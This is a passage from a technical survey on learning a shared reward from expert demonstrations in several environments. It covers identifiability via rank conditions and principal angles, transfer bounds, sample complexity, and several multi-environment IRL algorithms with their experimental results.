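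Transfer can also work in only one direction. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) describes a pair of environments with feature-based rewards in which a reward taught in the first carries over to the second, but one taught only in the second can fail in the first. The possible trajectories in the first environment allow more kinds of trade-off between features, so feedback there constrains more of the reward's weights. If demonstrations can be collected in either environment, the one that forces the expert to make more kinds of trade-off is the better choice, even if the robot will eventually work in the other.

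## Judging whether the environments differ enough for the data at hand

The rank condition gives a yes or no answer when the expert policies are known exactly. A finite number of demonstrations gives only estimates of those policies, and two environments can satisfy the condition but be so similar that estimation error hides the difference between them. The observer therefore needs to know how large that difference is relative to the estimation error.

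### Two environments that pass the test and still mislead

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show the problem with an example that has two states, two actions and a discount factor of 0.9. The expert's reward is 1 in state 1 and 0 in state 0 for either action, and the weight λ on randomness is 1. In the first environment, the next state is 0 with probability 0.75 whatever the agent does. In the second, that probability is 0.25, except that taking action 0 in state 0 raises it to 0.25 + β.

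The rank condition holds for any β above zero, however small. It fails when β is zero, because the agent then controls nothing in either environment, as in the weather example.

Suppose an algorithm returns the negated reward, which is −1 in state 1. The negated reward fits the first expert perfectly because that expert's actions don't affect the next state. In the second environment with β = 0.01, an expert with the true reward takes action 0 in state 0 with probability 0.4977, and one with the negated reward does so with probability 0.5023. An observer needs about 49,000 visits to state 0 to separate these probabilities by two standard errors. With β = 0.1, the probabilities are 0.476 and 0.524, and 450 visits are enough.

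The third environment in the example gives the agent real control. Action 0 in state 0 keeps the agent there, and every other move leads to state 1, which it can never leave. An agent with the true reward leaves state 0 with probability 0.79 at each step, but one with the negated reward does so with probability 0.04. Averaged over the two starting states, the negated reward costs the agent about 4.81 of a possible discounted total of 16.2, including the bonus for randomness. (The published formula for this environment names state 1 where it should name state 0. As printed, it gives a loss of about 1.1.)

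### Principal angles

Each environment's shaping terms form a subspace of the space of all rewards. The rank condition checks only whether two environments' subspaces share anything besides constant rewards. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour propose measuring the angles between the subspaces instead.

The first principal angle between two subspaces, θ₁, is the angle between the closest pair of directions, one from each subspace. Finding the closest pair again among directions perpendicular to those already chosen gives θ₂, and so on up to the largest angle, θmax. With |S| states there are |S| angles. The first is always zero because both subspaces contain the constants, and the second is above zero exactly when the rank condition holds.

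The computation takes three steps:

1. For each environment, stack the tables I − γT(a) for all actions into one matrix with |S| × |A| rows and |S| columns.
2. Find an orthonormal basis for the columns of each matrix.
3. Multiply the transpose of one basis by the other. The singular values of the product are the cosines of the principal angles.

Cosines of small angles are all very close to 1, so a routine that works with sines is more accurate for nearly parallel subspaces.

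With two states, only one angle matters. In the example above, the shaping direction is (0, 0, 1, 1) in the first environment and (0.9β, 0, 1, 1) in the second, apart from a constant. The first two entries are for actions 0 and 1 in state 0, and the last two are for the same actions in state 1. After subtracting each vector's mean, the angle between them is 0.37° for β = 0.01. The table compares this angle with those for the two-state pairs from the previous sections. Its last column gives the factor by which the angle can multiply errors, which the next part explains.

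| Pair of environments | θ₂ | 1 / sin²(θ₂/2) |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable actions, reversed actions | 84° | 2.2 |
| Reliable actions, actions that fail half the time | 42° | 7.8 |
| Reliable actions, actions that fail 20% of the time | 14° | 71 |
| The misleading example, β = 0.1 | 3.8° | 900 |
| The misleading example, β = 0.01 | 0.37° | 98,000 |

If two environments have similar transition probabilities, all their principal angles are small. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that the sine of the largest angle is at most γ/(1 − γ) × √(|S|/|A|) times the size of the difference between the transition tables. But environments with very different transition probabilities can still have small angles. In the misleading example, the chance of moving to state 0 falls from 0.75 to 0.25, yet without β the shaping directions would be identical. An experimenter who varies whatever is easiest to vary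 may therefore produce environments that look very different but add almost no information about the reward.

### What two environments guarantee

Suppose the learned reward nearly fits both experts, meaning that under this reward each expert's discounted total is within e of the best possible. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that in any environment with the same states and actions, a policy trained on the learned reward then loses at most

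e / ( η σ sin²(θ₂/2) )

of the true discounted total, where η and σ are constants that depend on the problem and on the form of the bonus for randomness.

The proof starts from a lemma about a single environment. Let d be the distance between two rewards after removing any part of their difference that is a shaping term in that environment. If an agent optimises one reward, its loss under the other is between σd²/2 and d²/(2η). If the learned reward fits an expert to within e, the lower bound implies that d is at most √(2e/σ), so the learned reward lies in a strip of that half-width around the set of rewards that fit this expert exactly.

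Each of the two experts gives a strip, and the strips cross at the true reward. Their overlap is a compact diamond if they cross at a wide angle and a long sliver if they are nearly parallel. By trigonometry, the overlap's farthest corner is √(2e/σ) / sin(θ₂/2) from the true reward. The lemma's upper bound converts this distance into a loss in the new environment, which gives the formula. In the misleading example, the negated reward lies far along the sliver.

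Expert mistakes can shift the estimate along the same narrow region. If each of K experts can deviate from optimal behaviour by a small amount, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour add 2K times that amount to e. More demonstrations do not reduce this term, because they only give a more precise estimate of what the experts do, mistakes included. With β = 0.01, an expert who habitually takes action 0 in state 0 half a percentage point too often makes the negated reward fit almost perfectly. A larger angle protects against such habits.

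For more than two experts, the theorem still holds with the largest θ₂ among all pairs, but its guarantee can be far too pessimistic. In the building example from the previous section, ten environments together determine the reward even though every pair fails the rank condition. Every pairwise θ₂ is then zero, so the theorem gives no guarantee.

### When one environment is enough

A reward learned from one environment may still work in a target whose dynamics are close to those of the demonstrations. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that the loss in the target is at most

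(2/η) × max( 2e/σ, D² sin²(θmax) ),

where D is the largest distance between any two rewards under consideration and θmax is the largest principal angle between the source and the target.

With one expert there is only one strip, and the learned reward can lie anywhere along it, up to a distance D from the true reward. This does no harm in the source environment, where moving along the strip only adds shaping terms. In the target environment, the set of equivalent rewards is tilted by at most θmax relative to the strip, so moving a distance D along the strip leads at most D sin(θmax) away from that set. Adding the strip's half-width and applying the lemma gives the bound.

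The two theorems use different angles. Between two sources, θ₂, the smallest angle after θ₁, should be large so that no direction of the reward remains uncertain. Between source and target, the largest angle, θmax, should be small so that the reward transfers safely. With two states these are the same angle, but in larger problems they can differ greatly. A local change, such as redirecting moves between two rooms in the building example, leaves θ₂ at zero but can make θmax large. Two environments that differ only in this way are not enough to identify the reward, and transfer from one to the other may still be unsafe.

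### How large the constants are

The guarantees require every policy to visit every state with some minimum frequency, and they weaken as that frequency falls. For the usual entropy bonus, 1/(ησ) contains the factor exp(2R / ((1 − γ)λ)), where R is the largest absolute reward. In a two-state problem with rewards between −1 and 1, γ = 0.9, λ = 1 and a uniformly random starting state, 1/(ησ) is about 10¹⁸. Even for the pair with reversed actions, which is nearly ideal, the theorem guarantees a loss below 0.1 only if the experts fit to within about 10⁻²⁰.

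The single-environment bound has the same problem. Suppose the target differs from the reliable environment only in that actions fail 1% of the time. The largest angle is then 0.57°, but the upper bound on the loss is about 6 per step, even though no policy in this example can lose as much as 3 per step.

These are worst-case constants, and actual losses can be far smaller. In the misleading example with β = 0.01, the second expert's discounted total under the negated reward is about 0.0001 below the best possible. The loss of 4.81 in the third environment is about 43,000 times as large, whereas the theorem's bound on this ratio is about 10²³. The theorem's dependence on the angle does match this example, since both the actual ratio and 1/sin²(θ₂/2) increase by a factor of about 110 when β falls from 0.1 to 0.01. Angles are therefore useful for comparing possible pairs of environments, but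 the bounds are too loose to help decide how many demonstrations to collect.

The constants grow quickly as experts become more deterministic. Halving λ from 1 to 0.5 multiplies the two-state constant by about a billion. An expert with a small λ almost never takes an inferior action, so the observer cannot estimate how inferior it is. Without steep regularisation of this kind, the lower half of the lemma fails. A bonus based on Tsallis entropy keeps inferior actions more common and avoids the exponential factor. For the reversed pair, it reduces the overall factor from about 3 × 10¹⁸ to 4 × 10¹². But the observer cannot choose how a human expert makes mistakes. More randomness is also not always better, because an expert who acts almost at random barely responds to the reward.

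### The wind experiment

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour tested the role of the angle on a grid of 36 cells. One expert acted in a north wind and the other in an east wind of the same strength. At each step, the wind pushed the agent one cell further with a probability equal to its strength, which was 0.01, 0.1, 0.5 or 1. They generated ten random rewards, each with values of +1 or −1 at ten random state-action pairs, and used λ = 0.3. They then recorded between 1,000 and 1,000,000 demonstrations per expert, each 100 steps long.

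The difference between the two experts' transition tables is proportional to wind strength, so a weak wind makes every principal angle small. θ₂ increased with wind strength. The learned reward was closer to the true one when the wind was stronger and when there were more demonstrations. When θ₂ was small, the result depended heavily on the algorithm's starting reward, as one would expect if very different rewards fit the data almost equally well.

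The experimenters also trained policies on the learned rewards in two new environments. One had a south wind of strength 1. The other had no wind but rotated the actions, so that "right" moved the agent down, "down" moved it left, and so on. In both, the loss was smaller when the experts' environments differed more, and the effect was stronger with the rotated actions. This is plausible, since rotation changes the effect of every action and so exposes errors in the reward that a change of wind may leave hidden.

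The experiment supports the theory's ordering of environments, but learning an unrestricted reward took a lot of data. The smallest data set contained 100,000 steps per expert for a reward with only 144 entries, and accuracy was still improving at much larger sizes. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour attribute this to overfitting and suggest restricting the reward to fewer parameters.

### When the dynamics are estimates too

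A simulator's dynamics may be known exactly, but those of a real system usually come from data. This undermines the plain rank test, because small random errors will almost always give a matrix full rank even if the true one falls short. Rolland and colleagues therefore require a margin. Suppose the estimated transition table for each action has an error of at most ε, measured by the most it can stretch a vector of length 1. Let ρ be the second-smallest singular value of the estimated rank matrix. The true environments satisfy the rank condition if

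ρ > ε √(2|A|) max(γ₁, γ₂).

The second-smallest value is the relevant one because the constant solution makes the smallest zero.

If both environments have the same discount factor γ, adding the same constant potential to both shows that ρ is at most (1 − γ)√(2|A|). However different the environments are, they cannot pass this test unless ε is below about (1 − γ)/γ, which is 0.11 for γ = 0.9 and 0.01 for γ = 0.99. The test therefore requires much better estimates of the dynamics when the experts are patient.

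Rolland and colleagues also prove that ε falls with the square root of the number of samples N. With probability at least 1 − δ, it is at most

|S| √( log(|S||A|/δ) / (2N) ),

plus a term that shrinks faster. For the two-state pair in which actions fail 20% of the time, about 860 samples of each action in each state are enough to pass with 95% confidence. For the misleading example with β = 0.01, ρ is about 0.0014, and the same calculation gives about 15 million samples. A grid of 100 cells with four actions and γ = 0.9 needs at least 3.6 million samples per action and cell, even if the environments are ideally different. The bound is conservative, and failing the test does not show that the true environments fail the rank condition.

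Estimated angles need a similar margin. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that the error in the sine of each angle is at most γ/(1 − γ) × √(|S|/|A|) times the combined error in the two stacked transition tables. With two states, two actions and γ = 0.9, the bound is nine times the combined error. An estimated θ₂ of 0.37° is then clearly above zero only if the combined error is below about 0.0007.

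### How fast the error falls with more demonstrations

The 2024 analysis of transfer guarantees that 128 K log(6|S||A|/δ) / e² trajectories from each of K experts are enough to fit the experts to within e with probability 1 − δ. For two experts, two states, two actions, e = 0.01 and 95% confidence, that is about 16 million trajectories per expert. When this guarantee is combined with the theorem on two environments, halving a small θ₂ multiplies this number by 16.

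*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) gives more favourable results for one environment and a reward that is a weighted sum of known features. It proves that the mismatch between the expert's trajectories and those of the learned policy falls in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrations, compared with 1/√n in earlier work. A hundred times as much data therefore reduces the guaranteed error a hundredfold instead of tenfold. The proof does not require the expert to visit every state. The paper also proves that, when the dynamics are deterministic and the model is correct, no method can estimate the weights at a faster rate, apart from logarithmic factors.

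But the 1/n rate applies to an error that weights each direction of the reward by its curvature, which measures how strongly a change in that direction affects the expert's behaviour. Where the curvature is small, the learned reward can be very wrong even when the weighted error is tiny. The guarantee also requires a minimum number of demonstrations, which increases as the smallest curvature falls. A direction that is almost a shaping term therefore remains poorly determined until there are many demonstrations, and it may be the direction that matters in the target.

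Villin and colleagues extend this kind of analysis to several environments by adding their curvatures. If demonstrations cycle through a fixed set of environments, their results imply that, after an initial phase, the loss in each environment falls roughly as the number of environments divided by n, the total number of demonstrations. The initial phase is longer if one cycle leaves some direction with little curvature. Choosing environments adaptively gives a rate of order 1/n that does not depend on how many environments are available.

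With a 1/n rate, halving a small θ₂ should require about four times as many demonstrations, not 16. In the misleading example, reducing β by a factor of 10 raised the number of visits needed from 450 to 49,000, about a hundredfold, which is consistent with this scaling.

Curvature also reflects how often the expert visits each state, whereas an angle depends only on the dynamics and counts all states equally. Two environments can therefore have a large θ₂ because of differences in states the expert rarely visits. However, curvature depends on the unknown reward, so estimating it requires some demonstrations first.

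In *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026) consider one source environment with demonstrations and one target environment with recorded transitions but no expert. Like Tran and colleagues, they remove the shaping ambiguity by assuming that the average reward in each state is known, in their case under a chosen "anchor" policy such as giving a hospital patient no treatment.

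The usual method estimates the reward from the source and then treats that estimate as exact when computing a policy for the target, so any error in fitting the source equations carries directly into the target. Hao and colleagues solve both sets of equations together, which cancels the direct effect of this error, although errors from estimating the source and target dynamics remain. Their general bound on the policy's loss shrinks only with the fourth root of the amount of data, so halving the bound takes 16 times as many samples from both environments. The source data must also cover the states that a good policy visits in the target.

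A test of the method used a simulator of sepsis treatment with 128 states and 8 actions, with 2,500 source episodes and 25,000 target episodes. At the lowest level of randomness in the target policy, joint estimation reduced the squared error in the target's state values from 83.4 to 6.7, but the loss of the resulting policy fell only from 0.171 to 0.168. A variant of the joint method had the same policy loss, although its reward error was more than three times that of the usual method. Reward accuracy can therefore be a poor guide to policy quality when the target is known.

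### Choosing one environment, two or more

These results suggest the following order of work.

1. Check the rank condition for all available environments together, with a margin if their dynamics are estimates. If an exogenous variable makes them fail, restrict the reward to known features or aim only at a named target that passes the transfer test of the previous section.

2. If the target is known, compute θmax between it and each possible source. If one source is very close, collect demonstrations there alone. Fit the reward several times from different starting values, train a policy in the target on each result, and compare them. If the policies disagree on anything important, one environment is not enough.

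3. Otherwise, compute θ₂ for every pair of environments and choose the pair with the largest value, provided that the expert will visit the states where the two differ. To set the number of demonstrations, simulate experts with a few plausible rewards and increase the sample until the fit recovers each reward well enough for the intended use.

4. If θ₂ is small for every pair, use three or more environments. Pairwise angles are then a poor guide, so use the second-smallest singular value of the rank matrix for the whole set, or the smallest curvature if some demonstrations are already available. Add environments that increase it.

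5. Before buying more demonstrations, compare the action probabilities that rival rewards predict in the chosen environments. If they differ by half a percentage point, as in the misleading example, an expert's ordinary habits can easily outweigh the difference. It is then better to change the environments, for example by using a stronger wind or a heavier load, than to record the same expert for longer.

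## Fitting one reward to demonstrations from known environments

Once the environments differ enough, an algorithm has to find the one reward that explains all the demonstrations. This section assumes that every demonstration is labeled with its environment and that the observer knows each environment's dynamics. The part on estimating dynamics drops the second assumption.

### One reward, several planning problems

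A pooled fit proposes a reward, works out how an expert with that reward would act in each environment, and compares the result with the demonstrations recorded there. With K environments, it minimises

L(r) = L₁(r) + L₂(r) + … + L_K(r),

where L_k(r) measures how badly the reward r explains the demonstrations from environment k. A common choice is minus the log probability of the recorded actions under the policy that is optimal for r in that environment. The reward is the same in every term but the policy is not, so evaluating a single candidate reward means solving K planning problems.

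The losses can be summed because the demonstrations are independent given the reward and the dynamics. Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2024) note in *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the objective differs from that of ordinary maximum-entropy IRL only in that each trajectory is paired with its dynamics.

Merging all the trajectories into one data set and running a standard algorithm on it is simpler, but this can destroy the information that the second environment was meant to provide. In the two-state example, actions are reliable in one environment and reversed in the other. The expert heads for state 1 with probability 0.71 in both, so it favours opposite buttons in the two environments. In the merged data, it presses each button half the time in each state. If we fit these choices under the reliable dynamics, the true reward has an average loss of 0.79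 per decision and a reward of zero everywhere has a loss of 0.69, so the zero reward fits better than the true one.

The pooled fit uses one reward but evaluates the demonstrations from each environment under that environment's dynamics. The true reward has a loss of 0.60 per decision in both environments. The shaped reward from the first section also has a loss of 0.60 in the reliable environment, but 12.2 in the reversed one. Fitting a reward to each environment separately and averaging the results is no substitute for the pooled fit, because with the simplest choice, r = λ log π, the preferences for the two buttons cancel and the average reward is constant.

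In 2006, Nathan Ratliff, Andrew Bagnell and Martin Zinkevich published maximum margin planning, an early method that learned from several environments. They trained it on maps that each had an example path. The method learned one set of weights that turned map features into travel costs, so that the example paths had lower costs than the alternatives by a margin. The aim was to imitate the demonstrator's route planning on new maps. Rolland and colleagues list it among the methods that select one of the many rewards that fit the demonstrations, without a guarantee that the selected reward is the expert's.

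The observer must also decide how much to weight each environment. If every recorded action counts equally, an environment with ten times as many demonstrations has ten times the influence. Weighting actions equally is efficient when the model of the expert is right, but when the model is only roughly right, averaging within each environment first prevents the largest data set from dominating the fit.

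### The gradient method

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour measure L_k by how far the expert's discounted total, including the bonus for randomness, falls short of the best possible total under the candidate reward. Their algorithm repeats four steps:

1. Solve the planning problem in each environment for the current reward.
2. Run the resulting policies in simulation, and record the discounted frequency of every state-action pair.
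3. In each environment, subtract the expert's frequencies from these, and add up the differences over all environments.
4. Move the reward a small step in the opposite direction, and if it leaves the permitted range, replace it with the nearest permitted reward.

Each update raises the reward for whatever the experts do more often than the current policies, and lowers it for whatever they do less often. The final reward is the average of the rewards from all the updates. The loss is convex, so the procedure cannot get stuck in a local minimum.

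The first step in the two-state example shows why the sum works. Starting from a reward of zero, the learner presses both buttons equally often and spends a quarter of its time on each state-action pair. The table gives the expert's frequencies minus the learner's, for λ = 1, a discount factor of 0.9 and a random starting state.

| State and action | Reliable | Reversed | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, stay | −0.16 | −0.03 | −0.19 |
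| 0, switch | −0.03 | −0.16 | −0.19 |
| 1, stay | 0.24 | −0.05 | 0.19 |
| 1, switch | −0.05 | 0.24 | 0.19 |

Either environment alone would bias the learned reward towards particular buttons. Summing their contributions cancels these biases, so the learned reward moves directly towards the true reward.

The guarantee requires a lot of computation in the worst case. To fit K experts to within e, the algorithm needs on the order of K²/e² reward updates. Each update involves solving K planning problems and simulating about K/e² trajectories per environment, ignoring logarithmic factors. For two experts and e = 0.01, ignoring constants as well, that comes to 40,000 updates, 80,000 planning problems and 1.6 billion simulated trajectories. With ten experts, the number of planning problems rises to 10 million. If the dynamics are known and the state space is small, one can compute the frequencies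 by solving a set of linear equations instead of simulating trajectories.

The analysis allows only rewards whose absolute values sum to at most 1. In the two-state example they sum to 2, but halving both the reward and λ would meet this limit without changing behaviour.

### Luck in the recorded transitions

Comparing frequencies has a weakness that appears only when transitions are random. Suppose actions fail half the time in the second environment, so the expert has no control there, and it happens to spend 60% of its discounted time in state 1. The model predicts 50% under any reward, so every update raises the reward for state 1 without ever closing the gap.

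The reliable environment reduces the error but does not eliminate it. If the only unknown is the bonus for being in state 1, and the data from the reliable environment are perfect, the summed frequencies match at a bonus of 1.70 instead of 1, because good luck in the demonstrations inflates the estimated preference for state 1.

Villin and colleagues correct this with a projection. Before summing the losses, they remove from each environment's term every direction of the reward that does not affect behaviour there. In the example, the second environment provides no information about the bonus, so its term drops out and the estimate returns to 1. The projection does not depend on the unknown reward, so they need to compute it only once per environment, from the behaviour of an agent that acts uniformly at random. The projection has no effect when the dynamics are deterministic.

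A loss based on the probability of the recorded actions avoids the problem in another way, because it takes the visited states as given and evaluates only the expert's actions in those states.

### Sampling many rewards instead of returning one

Bayesian IRL uses the demonstrations to update a prior distribution over rewards. It outputs a collection of plausible rewards, which differ in any direction that the environments leave undetermined. Kleine Buening and colleagues extend it to several environments by multiplying the probabilities of the recorded actions. Their expert, like the entropy-regularised one, chooses better actions with higher probability, but it judges each action as though it would act perfectly afterwards. The sampler can also infer how consistently the expert picks the better action, so the observer need not know this in advance.

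A standard sampler proposes a small change to the reward, re-plans in every environment, and accepts or rejects the change according to how well the new reward fits. Nakata and Arai (2020), in *Mini-batch Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Dynamics*, reduce the cost by looking at only a few environments at a time. At each step their method

1. picks a neighbouring reward,
2. draws N of the M environments at random,
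3. re-plans in those N if any of their stored policies is no longer optimal under the new reward, and
4. accepts the new reward if the average improvement in fit over the N environments exceeds a random threshold, which is scaled as if all M had taken part.

They tested it on a small grid where each cell had its own wind direction, or no wind, and the wind overrode the agent's move 30% of the time. Only one corner cell carried a reward. They used demonstrations from eight environments and varied N from one to eight. For each N, they trained policies on the learned reward and measured how much value these policies lost in 100 environments with other winds. The loss hardly changed, so re-planning in one environment per step did about as well as re-planning in all eight.

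That result may not hold in harder cases. Suppose a proposed reward fits seven environments as well as the current reward does, and only the eighth rules it out. With N = 1, the sampler misses the conflict seven times out of eight. It can move away later, but until then it collects samples of a wrong reward. A carefully chosen extra environment is supposed to exclude such rewards. In Nakata and Arai's test, the winds were random everywhere and the reward depended only on the state, so probably no single environment was essential.

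Nakata and Arai contradict themselves on whether more environments help. They write of an experiment with N = 1 that the loss decreases as the number of demonstration environments decreases, but in the introduction they conclude from their experiments that collecting demonstrations in several environments is better than in one. The first statement is probably a slip, since the second agrees with the theory and the purpose of the method. Either way, the paper is weak evidence on this question.

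Anyone implementing the method should also change two details. The published posterior formula leaves out the normalisation over actions in each state, so adding a constant to every reward would appear to improve the fit. The algorithm also stores new policies only for the environments it has just drawn, so when it next draws a different one, it may have to re-plan there for both the current and the proposed reward.

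### A shared reward network with separate shaping networks

Exact planning is impossible for a walking robot because its states and actions are continuous. Adversarial methods instead train two networks against each other. A discriminator learns to distinguish the expert's transitions from the learner's, and the learner's policy learns to make the two indistinguishable. Fu and colleagues built the discriminator so that one can extract a reward from it after training. Kleine Buening and colleagues extended this method to several environments.

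For environment i, the discriminator's score for a move from s to s' is

f_i(s,s') = g(s) + γh_i(s') − h_i(s).

Each discriminator compares exp(f_i) with the learner's probability of the action. All environments share the reward network g, but each has its own shaping network h_i and policy. In each round, every policy collects trajectories in its environment, the discriminators train on these and the expert's trajectories, and each policy then takes one optimisation step. At the end, the algorithm keeps only g.

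Each environment needs its own shaping network because h_i plays the role of the value function, which differs between environments even though the reward does not. For example, a cell beside the goal may be one step from it in one maze but many steps from it in another, where a wall separates them. A single shaping network could not represent both values, so g would have to account for the difference.

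Kleine Buening and colleagues tested the method on a continuous maze and on simulated robots in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. They varied the dynamics by adding walls to the maze and changing gravity and body features for the robots. Each learner received 50 expert trajectories. One learner's trajectories all came from the base environment, while another's were spread over several environments, which were chosen at random except for the base environment. The researchers then used the learned rewards to train new policies in ten test environments where no expert demonstrations had been recorded. The table shows the average return with its standard error, on a scale where 0 is a random policy and 100 is the expert.

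| Task | One environment | Several environments |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous maze | 52 ± 7 | 53 ± 12 |
| Hopper | 34 ± 4 | 56 ± 4 |
| HalfCheetah | 16 ± 7 | 40 ± 11 |
| Swimmer | 44 ± 8 | 53 ± 5 |

Pooling clearly helped on Hopper and probably on HalfCheetah, but the other differences are within the noise. Even the pooled rewards produced only about half of the expert's performance. On Swimmer, directly copying the expert's actions scored 130, so the changes in dynamics there hardly called for different behaviour. (Choosing the environments deliberately improved some of the results, which is the subject of a later section.)

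The comparison does not isolate the effect of a second environment on shaping, because both learners used a reward that depends only on the state, and this restriction already rules out much of the shaping in a single environment. The gains may come largely from demonstrations that cover more varied situations.

The method was also unstable, and the experimenters averaged the learned reward over the last ten rounds of training. *Transferable Reward Learning by Dynamics-Agnostic Discriminator Ensemble* (Luo, Cao and Yu, 2022) offers an explanation for one kind of failure. Late in training, the discriminator is trained only on policies that are nearly as good as the expert, and it loses its ability to evaluate bad ones. A new policy starts out bad, so it can receive misleading rewards early in its training. Luo and colleagues therefore use an ensemble of discriminators from throughout training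 as the reward. A multi-environment version would face the same problem in each environment.

### Whether the reward may depend on the action

Kleine Buening and colleagues insist that the reward depend only on the state. They argue that the meaning of an action changes with the dynamics, so it makes no sense for a reward shared by several environments to depend on the action. Yet Rolland and colleagues recovered an action-dependent reward, including the penalties for movement, in their noisy grid.

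The two positions differ on whether the environments share action labels, an assumption listed in the first section. If they do, an action's reward is the same in every environment while its consequences vary, so the pooled fit can separate that reward from the value of future states. If the same label means different things on different robots, there is no common action reward to find, and an action-dependent reward will be misleading.

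We can see what a state-only reward misses by adding a cost of 0.5 for pressing "switch" to the two-state example. The expert now heads for state 1 with the following probabilities:

| | From state 0 | From state 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable actions | 0.65 | 0.84 |
| Reversed actions | 0.78 | 0.56 |

A state-only reward predicts the same probability in all four cells. When fitted to long recordings of equal length from both environments, it predicts 0.72 and gives state 1 a bonus of 1.04. This is close to the true value of 1 because "switch" is the convenient button in one environment and the inconvenient one in the other. When fitted to the reliable environment alone, it gives a bonus of 1.53, because the penalty for pressing "switch" discourages the expert from leaving state 1. Pooling the recordings therefore partly protects the state bonus from this error, but the fitted reward still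 omits the penalty, so an agent trained on it would press "switch" too often.

If a state-only fit predicts 0.72 where the expert's frequencies range from 0.56 to 0.84, and there are enough demonstrations to rule out chance, the reward needs an action term. When action labels are not comparable across environments, the reward can often depend on measured quantities such as energy or force instead. It can then still penalize acting without assuming that "action 3" means the same thing in every environment.

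Luo and colleagues also consider state-only rewards too restrictive, but they learn from a single environment. They encode the state and the action separately, and train the encodings to carry as little information as possible about the next state, which leaves the discriminator little from which to build a shaping term. In four MuJoCo tasks with changed dynamics, policies trained on the resulting reward achieved higher returns than those from competing methods. However, an expert's behavior in one environment leaves one number per state undetermined whatever the algorithm, so the encoders must be selecting among rewards that fit equally well. The method assumes that the expert's reward is unrelated to the next state, which is false if the expert cares about something that also predicts where it will go next.

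### When the experts also differ in taste or skill

A pooled fit attributes every difference in behaviour to the dynamics, but real experts also differ in their habits and preferences. *Learning Causally Invariant Reward Functions from Diverse Demonstrations* (Ovinnikov, Bykovets and Buhmann, 2024) examines the effect of combining demonstrations from such experts into one data set under the single label "expert". If most of the experts happen to take the left-hand path, the learned reward will favour that path, although the choice of path has nothing to do with the task.

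Their remedy keeps the sources separate and adds a penalty to the loss. The reward is a weighted sum of features learned by a neural network. For each source, the penalty is the squared distance between the average features of the demonstrations and the average the model predicts. It is zero when no small change in the weights would improve the fit to any source. The penalty discourages features that suit one group of experts but not another, so the network moves towards features that work for all of them. The idea comes from causal inference, where a relationship that holds in every setting is more likely to be causal than one that holds only on average.

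In a gridworld test, three groups of experts took different paths from the bottom left corner to the top right. The first group was far larger than the others. (Ovinnikov and colleagues give the sizes as 400, 25 and 3 trajectories in one place and 40, 10 and 1 in another.) The ordinary maximum-entropy fit rewarded the recorded paths. With the penalty, the reward reflected all three routes, which should make it more useful if an obstacle blocks one of them.

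They also tested the penalty on five MuJoCo robots with ten expert trajectories each. After learning the reward, they changed the robot's body mass and trained a policy from scratch. The table gives the average true return when the penalty is added to Fu and colleagues' method. The middle column shows a common alternative that only forces the discriminator to be smooth.

| Robot | No penalty | Smoothness penalty | Invariance penalty |
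|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 581 | 1194 | 1880 |
| Walker2d | −3 | 3388 | 4163 |
| Hopper | 78 | 3383 | 3335 |
| HalfCheetah | 2046 | 4389 | 4478 |
| Humanoid | 4452 | 1789 | 5108 |

On four of the five robots, the smoothness penalty alone accounts for much of the improvement, and on two of those the invariance penalty adds almost nothing. The invariance penalty helps most clearly on Humanoid, where the smoothness penalty made performance worse. Results for Ant varied too much between runs to be certain of the difference there. Ovinnikov and colleagues tuned the strength of the penalty separately for each robot, and they name this tuning as the method's main limitation.

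These experiments changed the dynamics only in the tests, so they do not show that the penalty helps when the dynamics vary during training. The training demonstrations varied because the experts had different preferences in the gridworld and random noise in their actions on the robots. Ovinnikov and colleagues mention different dynamics as another case where their assumptions hold, but the penalty would then have to compare each expert with a model that plans under that expert's own dynamics. With unlimited data, that penalty would be zero for every reward that fits all the experts exactly, so it could not choose between those rewards and could not replace environments that differ enough. It could still help when there are few demonstrations or when the experts' preferences differ slightly.

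In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) handle differences in skill by requiring a declared level of suboptimality for each demonstrator. Under the true reward, no demonstrator can be worse than declared, so each declaration limits the possible rewards. The method keeps the rewards that satisfy all the limits, and adding demonstrators can shrink this set but never enlarge it. One of its guarantees holds without any near-optimal demonstrator, provided the demonstrators together cover enough of the states and actions. Kim and colleagues vary the quality of the experts and not the dynamics, but one could impose the same kind of limits in several environments, for example when an observer trusts the expert more on dry roads than on ice.

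### Estimating the dynamics at the same time

So far the observer has known the dynamics. The usual alternative is to estimate them first and then fit the reward as though the estimate were exact. Demonstrations are a poor source for this, since an expert rarely enters bad states or takes bad actions. Herman, Gindele and colleagues (2016), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics*, instead estimate both together. Their model has three sets of parameters, for the reward, the real dynamics and the dynamics that the expert believes in. The probability of a trajectory is a product over its steps of

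π(a|s) × P(s'|s,a),

where the policy π depends on the reward and the expert's beliefs, and P is the real dynamics.

If the expert knows the real dynamics, the second and third sets are the same, and the expert's choices are evidence about the dynamics. A hiker's repeated detours around a forest suggest that it is hard to cross, even if nobody has recorded a crossing.

The algorithm starts with dynamics estimated by counting transitions. It then alternates between solving the expert's planning problem and adjusting all the parameters to make the demonstrations more probable. Each adjustment requires computing how a change in each parameter would affect the value of every action in every state. With p parameters, a direct solution takes on the order of p(|S||A|)³ operations. An iterative solution takes on the order of p(|S||A|)² per pass and can start from the previous round's result.

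Herman and colleagues tested this on a grid laid over a satellite image. Moves succeeded with probability 0.8 in open terrain and 0.3 in forest. The reward had two features, image brightness and the goal, and the dynamics had 45 parameters. To predict the expert well, the joint method needed far fewer demonstrations than two methods that estimated the dynamics by counting. It also did better when the researchers transferred the learned reward and dynamics to a second image.

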